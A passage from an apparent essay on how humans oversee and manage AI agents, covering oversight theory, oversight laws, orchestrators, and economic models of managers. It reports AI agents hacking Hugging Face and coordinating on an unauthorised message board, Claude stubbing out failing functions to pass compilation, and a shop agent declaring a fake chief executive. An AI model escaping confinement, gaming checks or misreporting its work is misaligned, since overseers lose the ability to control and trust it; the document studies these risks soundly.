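The other premises depend more on how capable the AI agent is. In the comments on the Understanding AI article, a reader objected that confinement works only if the AI agent can't hack its way out, and approval only if it can't persuade people to approve. AI agents have since compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so the worry about confinement is no longer hypothetical. AI models have also out-argued champion debaters in experiments. The same reader pointed out that an AI agent could win approval without arguing, by reliably producing very good plans until people stopped checking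 them closely.

Another reader thought workers would defer to any system that their bosses kept calling superhuman, just as some lawyers had filed AI-written briefs without checking them. Lee replied that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble, and that their profession had learned from it. A profession can learn this way only if somebody discovers the mistake. A judge can check whether a cited case exists, but the mistakes of a much more capable AI agent may be harder to find.

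The example of the forgotten goal is also weaker than it looks, because a better AI agent might ask the chief executive the question that reminds her, as a good architect asks about forgotten goals before drawing anything. The agent would then need her answer, but not her review. One contributor to the discussion defended Lee with cases where the missing fact is in somebody's head, such as a part that failed the last time the factory used it and cost $50,000. These cases are a good reason to consult people who know the factory, but those people needn't be the ones who approve the plan.

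Some decisions cannot wait for human approval. A reader gave the example of a bodyguard, who is little use if he has to wait for approval while an enemy's AI system acts at once. Lee accepted that combat is one of the harder cases and that armies will give machines some authority, with bad consequences. He expects generals to keep the larger decisions, such as how many drones to send to one part of a battlefield. On the railway, the planner has months to study a new timetable but perhaps a minute to decide which late train should wait. She could leave decisions about late trains to the AI agent and set rules for them in advance. Having more time does not fully protect human control over the larger decisions, though, since a general who chooses between three plans from an AI system depends on it for the options and probably for the facts about each.

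Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, or in a "fast takeoff", where one AI system rapidly improves itself until it is more powerful than all of humanity. He thinks many people worried about AI underrate the importance of knowledge, relationships and physical resources relative to intelligence. His argument is fairly convincing for AI agents that are somewhat better than their managers and whose mistakes people can find. For much more capable agents, it depends on his view that intelligence has limits, which he states but does not defend at length.

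### Meaningful and nominal oversight

Lee stayed nominally in control of Claude Code while he approved commands he did not understand. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for oversight to be more than nominal. The paper treats "effective" and "meaningful" as the same thing and assumes that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

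1. **Causal power.** The overseer can do something that really changes the outcome. A stop button that is not connected to anything doesn't count.
2. **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to see the danger and choose a suitable response, though she need not understand everything.
3. **Self-control.** She can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who has watched a fleet of self-driving cars do nothing interesting for six hours may no longer be able to pay attention.
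4. **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, and has no conflicting aim such as avoiding the report she must write whenever she overrules the system.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she does the job. This explains why it is wrong to blame the planner for the proof if she lacks the knowledge to oversee the AI agent effectively, since fair blame requires that same knowledge.

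All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. Time also matters, because an overseer with two seconds to react may lack both the knowledge and the power she would have with more time. Oversight is nominal if the overseer would almost never improve the outcome.

Laws can demand these conditions more easily than people can meet them. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Under those seven, overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green argues that the evidence is discouraging on all three. Judges who could overrule a risk score often did so in harmful ways. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong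 recommendations more. People still relied too much on automated systems after training and explicit instructions to verify them.

There are exceptions, such as an evaluation Green mentions of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Most of his evidence also concerns simple scoring tools, which could not answer an overseer's questions. But the overseers could often have understood those tools, whereas the planner cannot count on understanding her AI agent.

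An approver might have signed 1,000 proposals and never refused one. If the AI agent gets one proposal in a hundred wrong, about ten of those were bad. If she could catch half of all errors, she would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing all ten, so her oversight is almost certainly nominal. But if the AI agent makes one error in 10,000 proposals, there was probably nothing to catch, and her record is little evidence of how well she oversees it. Refusals can be very rare and still matter, as with Anthropic's automated monitor. Under some official guidance, people who agree with an algorithm too often may not count as overseeing it. Green objects that this pushes people to overrule the algorithm more often, although they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Planting errors among the proposals would test the approver without that side effect.

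A railway owner who judges an AI agent only by results may never look at a timetable. He checks how many trains were late last month and replaces the agent if there were too many. His oversight of lateness is meaningful because he can see the problem, he has the power to act, and a bad month does no permanent damage. His knowledge is still incomplete, since the agent may have cancelled trains to improve the figures. His oversight of collisions is close to nominal, because the first result he sees could be a disastrous crash.

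A board that can shut down a system it does not understand has more power than the owner, because it can act before the harm. Whether it uses that power at the right moment depends on what a shutdown costs and on whether somebody or something warns it, preferably without relying on the AI agent. If stopping the trains for a day costs £1 million and would prevent a £500 million disaster, the board should stop them whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. If the railway has dismissed everyone who could run the line by hand, so that a shutdown costs £50 million, the board should wait until the chance is above 10%, and by then it may be too late. Sterz and colleagues would still count the shutdown as a real option, since they distinguish unattractive options from ones that only appear to exist. But the board will use it less and less as the railway comes to depend on the AI agent. Keeping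 the old timetable and a few trained staff in reserve would make this oversight more meaningful, even if no board member learned anything about the proof.

### Whether competition will remove the reviewer

Even if review is useful, a company may not be able to afford it. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies, governments and armies might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to rivals that do.

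*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without a sudden takeover by AI. As AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind those that give up control, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Companies would also stop training people for work they expected AI to take over. Eventually, fewer people would be able to review the AI's work, even at companies that still wanted it reviewed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, companies would have more time to find out which kinds of review were worth paying for.

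Lee answers that many organisations could already be far more productive if they cut their bureaucracy, but choose not to. Software engineers at banks and healthcare companies complain about how slow work is. Their managers accept this because a serious mistake could bring fines, lawsuits and the end of a career, while extra speed would gain them little. Lee concedes that AI agents may push some of these organisations to take more risk, but finds it implausible that competition would make them give up human review altogether.

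Each side could be right in some cases. Suppose a human review costs £200, including the delay, and catches half of all harmful errors. Each error costs the company £100,000 but does £1 million of harm in total, including harm to people outside the company.

| Harmful errors by the AI agent | Average loss to the company that one review prevents | Average total harm that one review prevents |
|---|---|---|
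| 1 in 100 decisions | £500 | £5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 decisions | £50 | £500 |
| 1 in 10,000 decisions | £5 | £50 |

In the first row, the company keeps the reviewer out of self-interest, as Lee expects. In the second, it drops her, even though society would gain from keeping her. Competition adds to the pressure to drop her, but the company would save money by doing so even without rivals. Full liability would solve this, because each error would then cost the company £1 million, making the £200 worth spending. In the last row, the review costs more than all the harm it prevents, so nobody gains from it.

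The example assumes that everyone knows the error rate and that the reviewer keeps catching half the errors. A company that overestimates its AI agent will drop review too early. If the reviewer catches fewer errors as the AI agent improves, her value falls even faster than in the table.

Lee is probably right that few companies in high-risk industries will abandon review altogether, but they may shrink it a great deal. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for doing so. A company chooses how reliable the work must be, and the method looks for the cheapest arrangement of AI and human review that meets this target, then tests it on new cases. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, tried it with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone's kidneys had failed after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4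 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

A hospital that chose between these two on cost would therefore prefer the one that needs about a quarter less human review. This gives AI companies a reason to compete on reducing review. Less review need not make the work less safe, provided the target is high enough and the reviewers see the right cases. But somebody has to choose the target, and a company under pressure from rivals could choose a lower one.

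The pressure also varies between industries. A railway with the only line into town can approve timetables slowly without losing passengers to a faster rival. A trading firm, or a company defending its computers against an AI-driven attack, can lose a great deal in the time it takes to read a proposal. Review is most likely to disappear in businesses like these, and one company can't solve the problem by being more conscientious than its competitors.

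### Laws that require a human

A law can relieve this pressure by making every competitor keep the reviewer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues explain that overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Each requirement applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

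These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes the amending law that delayed them, which took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of them were due to start. According to the National Law Review, the start date for AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 14 will apply to AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery from 2 August 2028.

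Sterz and colleagues find most of their four conditions in the article, but criticise it for mixing very specific demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as a proper understanding of the system's limits. They expect the courts to have to decide what counts as effective oversight. A strict court might rule that nobody can effectively oversee an AI system that no person can follow, which would bar the system from all high-risk work. A lenient court might accept a stop button and a good track record, which would keep a human in the job but might leave her with only nominal oversight.

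California has passed a narrower law. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that a person must bring their own evidence rather than merely approve the system's decision.

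According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on an AI system for a decision must have a human corroborate it. The reviewer may use the information behind the system's output or other material, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. An earlier version of the bill called for an "independent investigation" by the reviewer, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A reviewer who only rereads the data the system used may well repeat its mistake.

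The law is still stricter than the rules Green criticised, which barred only "solely" automated decisions, so an employer could comply by having a person rubber-stamp them. Under this law, the reviewer has to look at evidence. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the result, so a dismissed worker knows what to challenge.

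The same day, Newsom signed other bills that reserve work for people. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Another bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026).

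These laws protect patients, clients and employees, and create work for human managers only as a side effect. A company could meet the duty to corroborate by having one trained reviewer handle every dismissal at a dozen sites. The version of the No Robo Bosses Act that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments. The version he signed does not require a human to corroborate those decisions. Under it, an AI system in California may still assign a worker's tasks and grade the results, as long as a person checks the evidence before the company disciplines or fires anyone.

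## AI agents that manage other AI agents

The No Robo Bosses Act stops software from firing people on its own, but it does not protect AI agents. An AI system can therefore assign tasks to AI agents, grade their results and stop using agents that perform poorly, all without human approval. Developers call an AI agent that manages others in this way an orchestrator. It splits a job into parts, gives them to other AI agents, and combines or checks their results. If the railway buys an orchestrator, the planner may stop managing the AI agents that write timetables and manage only the orchestrator.

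### How an orchestrator works

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the orchestrator behind Claude's research feature, which answers questions by sending several AI agents to search at once. If the planner asked it how other countries run more trains on single-track lines, it would go through roughly these steps:

1. The orchestrator works out an approach and saves its plan. It can keep only about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in view at once, and without a saved plan it could lose the thread of a long job.
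2. It creates several other AI agents, its workers, and briefs each one. One might get Japan and another Sweden. A good brief gives an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and a clear limit to the task.
3. The workers search in parallel, each with its own working memory.
4. Each worker sends back a condensed answer, and the orchestrator combines them.
5. If something is missing, the orchestrator changes its plan or creates more workers. If a tool is failing, the system tells the AI agent using it, which can look for another way. If an error interrupts the work, the system resumes from where it stopped instead of starting again.
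6. A separate AI agent matches the claims to their sources, and the planner gets her report.

No human is involved between her question and the report. Other systems refer some decisions to a human. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that AI agents do so on their own initiative when an instruction breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough that someone should confirm it.

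Early versions of Anthropic's orchestrator often gave workers instructions that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both looked into 2025 supply chains. The orchestrator also created as many as 50 workers for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers responded by writing guidance on how to delegate. A simple fact needs one worker and three to ten tool calls, while a comparison might need two to four workers and complex research more than ten.

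So people were still managing, one level up:

| Function | What the orchestrator did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals | Turned a broad question into narrower ones | Asked the broad question |
| Assign | Chose the number of workers and briefed them | Wrote the rules for delegating |
| Monitor | Read the workers' answers, but could not steer them while they worked | Watched simulated runs step by step to see where they went wrong |
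| Judge | Decided whether the findings were sufficient | Tested the system and found faults that automated tests had missed |
| Intervene | Created more workers or changed the plan | Rewrote the instructions |
| Answer for the result | Nothing | All of it |

The entry for judging refers to a problem that human testers noticed. The AI agents kept choosing web pages written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs that were more reliable but ranked lower. The engineers then added advice about source quality.

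AI has started to do some of this higher-level work too. Anthropic built an AI agent that tries out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrites the tool's description. AI agents that later used the new description finished their tasks 40% faster.

### When a managing layer helps

On Anthropic's own test of research questions, a Claude Opus 4 agent managing cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The multi-agent system did especially well on questions with many separate parts, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500.

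But the team also used far more computation. Anthropic's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many. On another test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from good management.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by giving single AI agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In one structure, an orchestrator directed the workers and checked their output. In another, the workers never communicated, and a program simply joined their answers together.

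| Task | Success rate of a single AI agent | Relative change with an orchestrator | Relative change with unmanaged workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

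With an orchestrator, success at financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, but success at Minecraft planning fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. Across all six tasks, the orchestrated teams did about as well as a single AI agent (46.3% against 46.6%) but took nearly four times as many turns.

The financial questions were easy to split up, because one worker could read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third could look at its operations. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single AI agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. For a team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory (which every worker could already see) to another and the crafting to a third, and the team used up its budget on messages.

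The orchestrated teams did better than the unmanaged ones on five of the six tasks. On most of these tasks, management mainly offset the harm caused by dividing the work, and not dividing it would have worked as well or better.

Kim and colleagues also report that unmanaged teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how often the teams failed. A single AI agent failed about 53% of the tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as often. The unmanaged teams failed only about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent did.

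Teams of AI agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This was the study's most robust result, though the full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in cases not used to fit it. If the result holds, better AI models will make orchestrators unnecessary for many of today's tasks. People may then use orchestrators for larger jobs that no single agent can finish.

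To see how a manager less capable than its staff would perform, one of the study's smaller experiments mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web research task. With models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, Kim and colleagues found that a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak orchestrator also beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. With the other two companies' models it did worse than the all-strong team, and across a wider set of mixtures, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than their all-strong equivalents. So a weaker manager usually lowered performance, but by less than weaker workers did. The workers were presumably not trying to mislead their manager.

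Larger teams also need more coordination. Kim and colleagues concluded that when more than three or four AI agents share a fixed computation budget, each has too little left for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that AI agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Teams that use the fewest tokens per agent don't necessarily produce the best work.

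### An AI shopkeeper with an AI boss

Most of these tests last minutes or hours and have an answer key. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer trial in which a Claude-based AI agent called Claudius sold snacks and novelties to the company's staff. At first Claudius worked alone and lost money, partly because it gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another AI agent, Seymour Cash, to manage it. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back and get approval for financial decisions.

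Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the shop more per item than discounts because the shop gave up the whole price. The number of discounts alone would therefore have made Cash seem stricter than it was.

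The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite Cash. Claudius got newer models, better tools and new instructions in the same phase, and there was no second shop without a boss for comparison. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A third AI agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, worked well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

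Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. When an engineer suggested fixing a price for a large quantity of onions months in advance, both were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius had also caused trouble before Cash took over. During a vote on what to call the new boss, it announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the project had to take back control.

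People also worked for the AI agents, delivering stock and filling shelves. Claudius tried to hire one of these people as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. In a company run by AI agents, people could end up at the bottom of the organisation as well as at the top.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

In May 2026 one software engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to do a job that he thinks would have taken three people about a year. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Bun kept having memory errors because it was written in Zig, a language that relies on programmers to release memory correctly by hand. Another language, Rust, detects many of these errors before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of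 Zig into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000.

Sumner organised the work into about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand out tasks to AI agents. In a typical loop, one copy of Claude changed the code, two others looked only for reasons the change was wrong, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute. None of the translated code ran at first, and at one stage it had about 16,000 compiler errors. Further workflows divided these among the copies, which fixed them.

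He could not have read everything. The finished change added more than a million lines, and reading one line a second without sleeping would have taken longer than the project did. His contribution lay elsewhere:

- He decided that the memory errors justified a rewrite, and that the new code should copy the old structure closely so that his team could still maintain it.
- He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and read through the resulting guide.
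- He tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448.
- He watched the workflows and had Claude change them when they went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible.
- He sampled the translated code, comparing it with the original, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.
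- He confirmed that the tests were actually running, and then made the decision to merge the new code into the project.

In one case, Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, and it replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. He then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours.

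An AI agent could probably have done some of these things, such as noticing that workers were deleting one another's files. Claude changed the workflows itself once Sumner had described the problem. Sumner's hardest contributions to replace were his choice of the project's purpose and his authority to commit Bun to it. Nobody has repeated the job without him, so it is hard to say how much worse the result would have been.

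He also had an advantage that most managers will lack. Bun's existing test suite made over a million separate checks and was written in a language that worked equally well with the old and new versions. When Claude finished, every test passed on every platform, and nobody had removed or skipped any. The planner has no such tests for her timetable.

The tests did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and updated some data. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust dropped it from the version that users received, so the data stopped updating. Reviewers checking the translation against the original could easily approve a line like that.

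Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has reasons to present the project favourably. But outsiders can verify part of his account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which suggests that the new version of Bun is in everyday use.

The port is strong evidence that one person can manage many AI agents on work that tests can check. It is weaker evidence about whether a person can manage an AI agent much smarter than they are. Claude was vastly faster than Sumner, but Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself and could understand any line he chose to read.

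### How errors spread through a team

When an orchestrator misunderstands its goal, it passes the mistake on to every worker. If the planner asks for fewer late trains, the orchestrator might tell twenty workers to find trains to cancel. Each worker could follow its instructions and pass every check against them, but the railway would still get the wrong timetable.

The planner would have trouble seeing this. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points out that even an AI supervisor cannot see everything in its workers' working memory, often cannot see their full reasoning, and cannot read their intentions from the numbers inside the model. The planner sees even less, because she mostly gets the orchestrator's summary of the workers' summaries. If the orchestrator had aims of its own, it could choose what to leave out of its summary.

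In a well-known 2025 study, Cemri and colleagues examined ordinary failures in AI teams. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) summarises their data as 1,642 records from seven software systems, with 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version, with just over 200 records, about 42% of failures came from how people or systems had specified the work, 37% from poor coordination between AI agents, and 21% from inadequate checking. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that better models alone will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail if its structure is bad.

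Adding AI managers does little to catch mistakes that all copies of a model tend to make. Suppose a team's work contains 100 errors, 40 of them in a blind spot that every copy of the model shares. A manager running on the same model catches 90% of the other 60 but none of the 40.

| Who checks the work | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| One AI manager on the same model | 46 |
| Two AI managers on the same model, one after the other | 40.6 |
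| Three AI managers on the same model | 40.1 |
| One AI manager on the same model, then a person who catches a third of all errors | 30.7 |

The person in the last row is much worse at checking than the AI manager, but she catches more of the errors it misses than any number of further copies of it could. Her catch rate of a third is about what Shi's unaided committees managed, though they also rejected many correct answers. An AI manager from another company might help too, but probably less than a person would, because different companies' models share many of their mistakes.

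An error can also gain credibility as it moves through a team. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team ended up confident in an estimate that little evidence supported. In another case, the agents criticised one another's views, and the pressure to agree led them to drop a correct minority view.

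Tomašev and colleagues describe a related danger in long chains of delegation. People who accept a manager's authority will carry out a certain range of instructions without much thought, and AI models do the same with any request that doesn't trigger their safety training. If one AI agent slightly misstates what a person wanted and the task then passes through two more agents, each may follow its instructions faithfully without checking whether they still make sense. An AI worker may also be reluctant to challenge an orchestrator, since developers train models to follow instructions and models tend to agree with whoever is asking.

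All of these failures can happen even when AI agents communicate only as their designers intended, but agents sometimes communicate in other ways too. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the board, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), although each was supposed to be working in its own isolated environment.

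### Who judges the top manager

If an orchestrator manages twenty AI agents, a person or another system has to notice when it manages them badly. A second orchestrator could watch the first, but it would also have to be checked. Adding a third would raise the same problem, and every extra level is another place where the system can fail.

A test can stop this regress because it does not depend on another judge's opinion. If a change to Bun made a test fail, that failure stood no matter how many copies of Claude had approved the change. But somebody still has to choose the tests, check that the workers haven't weakened them, and decide whether passing them is enough. After every test had passed and he had merged the code, Sumner still did not feel confident enough to release it.

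*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that autonomous AI systems need human judgment as part of their structure. It notes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, so checking each component cannot replace checking the whole. News of what the system has done must also reach someone who can act on it. This is a good argument for checking the whole system, but it doesn't show that a person has to do it, because another AI system could receive the same news and have the power to act.

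The case for involving a person is clearer when the question is who has the right to decide, because an orchestrator gets its authority over its workers from the railway's owners, the voters and the law. The right to withdraw that authority matters only if somebody with that right is paying attention.

Two railways could use the same orchestrator. At one, a planner reviews the results each week and can restore the old timetable. At the other, the only oversight is an auditor's yearly visit. On most days the two would run equally well, and the second would save the planner's salary.

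Now suppose that once in twenty years the orchestrator develops a fault that its AI checkers all miss. The fault costs £50,000 a week until someone stops it, and the auditor is certain to find it after a year. The planner's value then depends on how likely she is to notice it in any given week:

| Who watches the orchestrator | Average time until someone stops the fault | Average cost of the fault | Average saving per year from employing the planner |
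|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the audit | 52 weeks | £2.6 million | n/a |
| A planner with a 1% chance of noticing each week | 41 weeks | £2.0 million | £28,000 |
| A planner with a 30% chance of noticing each week | 3.3 weeks | £0.2 million | £122,000 |

A planner who costs the railway £60,000 a year is worth employing if she has a 30% chance, but not if she has a 1% chance. A planner who reads only the orchestrator's reports may well have the lower chance. She could improve it by talking to drivers, looking at complaints and occasionally inspecting a worker's output directly, as Sumner did with the code.

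Weekly checks would not stop a timetable from causing a collision on its first day. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter control over tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database, than over tasks like drafting an email. On the railway, the orchestrator could then adjust platform numbers by itself but would need approval to put a new timetable into service.

Neither job necessarily fills her week. If checking one orchestrator takes a day, five railways could share her.

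## How many human managers economic models leave

If one planner can manage the orchestrators of five railways, the other four railways may not need their own planner. How many human managers are still needed depends on how often AI agents need a manager and how much of the manager's time each case takes. Economists modeled this long before AI agents existed.

### Passing hard problems up

Luis Garicano proposed the model in 2000 to explain why companies have layers. Workers attempt every problem and pass the ones they can't solve, known as exceptions, to a manager who knows more. This frees her from routine work to focus on problems that only she can solve.

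In the version that Ide and Talamàs (2023) use in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, each worker takes on one problem in a given period, say a day, and solves a share *z* of them. Each exception takes up a fraction *h* of the manager's day, whether or not she can solve it. A worker therefore uses *h*(1 − *z*) of her day on average, and her span of control, the number of workers she can direct, is

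1 / (*h*(1 − *z*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that each worker handles one problem a day, and that each problem the workers can't solve takes a tenth of their manager's day. If the workers solve 80% of their problems, she can direct 50 of them. If they solve 98%, she can direct 500, and the company needs only a tenth as many managers for the same work. An AI agent might handle ten problems a day. She could then direct only a tenth as many agents, but they would get through the same number of problems, so for AI agents it is more useful to count problems than workers.

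The formula says how many exceptions reach the manager, but not whether she can do anything about them. Garicano's model assumes that she can solve at least some of the problems that defeat her workers. Suppose she can solve 99% of all problems, including every problem her workers can solve. She always has time for ten exceptions a day, but she becomes less useful as the workers improve:

| Problems the workers solve | Span of control | Share of exceptions she can solve | Extra problems solved per day because of her |
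|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 95% | 9.5 |
| 98% | 500 | 50% | 5 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

By the time a human manager directs 1,000 workers, she has nothing to tell them. If the workers are AI agents, it would make more sense for them to pass the cases they can't handle to a stronger AI model than to her.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it puts all knowledge on a single scale, where anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. Real people and AI models make different mistakes, as Shi's committees showed. Even a less accurate manager could therefore solve some of a better worker's exceptions, if the worker knew when to ask.

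### Adding the time it takes to check

Garicano's workers know when they are stuck. An AI agent may confidently hand in a wrong answer, so a careful manager also has to check the work that it doesn't pass up. If checking each piece of work takes a fraction *v* of her day, her span of control becomes

1 / (*v* + *h*(1 − *z*)).

If each check takes 2% of a manager's day, or about ten minutes, her span with AI agents that solve 98% of their problems falls from 500 to about 45. Making the agents perfect would raise her span only to 50, because she would still spend ten minutes checking each piece of work. Halving the time per check instead would raise it to 83. Once AI agents are this good, a company that insists on human checking gains more from faster checks than from better agents.

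It would gain far more by letting AI do the checking. If an AI system checks everything and the manager rechecks one piece of work in a hundred, her span rises to about 455. If a stronger AI also handles 19 of every 20 exceptions, her span rises to about 3,300.

It is unclear whether the manager is still overseeing anything. By checking a sample of the work, she can learn a good deal about common faults but very little about rare ones. Suppose the AI checker misses ten serious errors in 10,000 pieces of work. If she looks at 100 pieces, she has about a 10% chance of coming across any of the ten, and she would then have to recognise it as an error.

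### Managers per problem and managers in total

A larger span means fewer managers for a given amount of work, but the amount of work may also grow. The table continues the invented example, starting from workers who solve 80% of their problems and a manager who checks everything.

| Arrangement | Problems per manager per day | Managers needed for 100,000 problems a day | Output needed to keep 4,000 managers employed |
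|---|---|---|---|
| Workers solve 80%, and the manager checks everything | 25 | 4,000 | The same |
| AI agents solve 98%, and the manager checks everything | 45 | 2,200 | 1.8 times as much |
| AI agents solve 98%, AI checks everything, and the manager rechecks 1% | 455 | 220 | 18 times as much |
| As above, but a stronger AI also handles 95% of exceptions | 3,333 | 30 | 133 times as much |

Suppose AI cuts the price of a service by 90% and customers keep spending the same total amount, so they buy ten times as much of it. If human managers still check everything, the industry needs 22,000 of them, more than five times as many as before. If AI does most of the checking, the industry needs 2,200, a little over half as many as before.

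Demand will not grow that much everywhere. People might well want ten times as much software or legal advice if it were cheap enough, but a railway needs only one timetable. Even in industries that grow quickly, the number of managers depends heavily on who checks the work.

### AI that creates managers and AI that replaces them

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to a Garicano-style economy to see which people end up as managers. In their model, people differ in how much they know. Some work on problems, and others, called solvers, help workers who get stuck. All AI agents know the same amount, and there are more of them than people have time to work with.

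The effect on management depends on the AI's level of knowledge. "Basic" AI has the knowledge of someone who would have been a worker before AI arrived. It makes routine work cheap, which increases the demand for solvers, the people who handle exceptions, so some former workers become solvers. "Advanced" AI has the knowledge of someone who would have been a solver. It makes help with exceptions cheap, so the least knowledgeable solvers move into routine work.

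The economists illustrate this with an economy in which knowledge is evenly spread and each request for help takes half as long as working on a problem. Their equations imply the following shares of solvers:

| What the AI knows | Share of people who are solvers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24% |
| More than 42.5% of people (basic) | 47% |
| More than 85% of people (advanced) | 15% |
| More than 99% of people | At most 1% |

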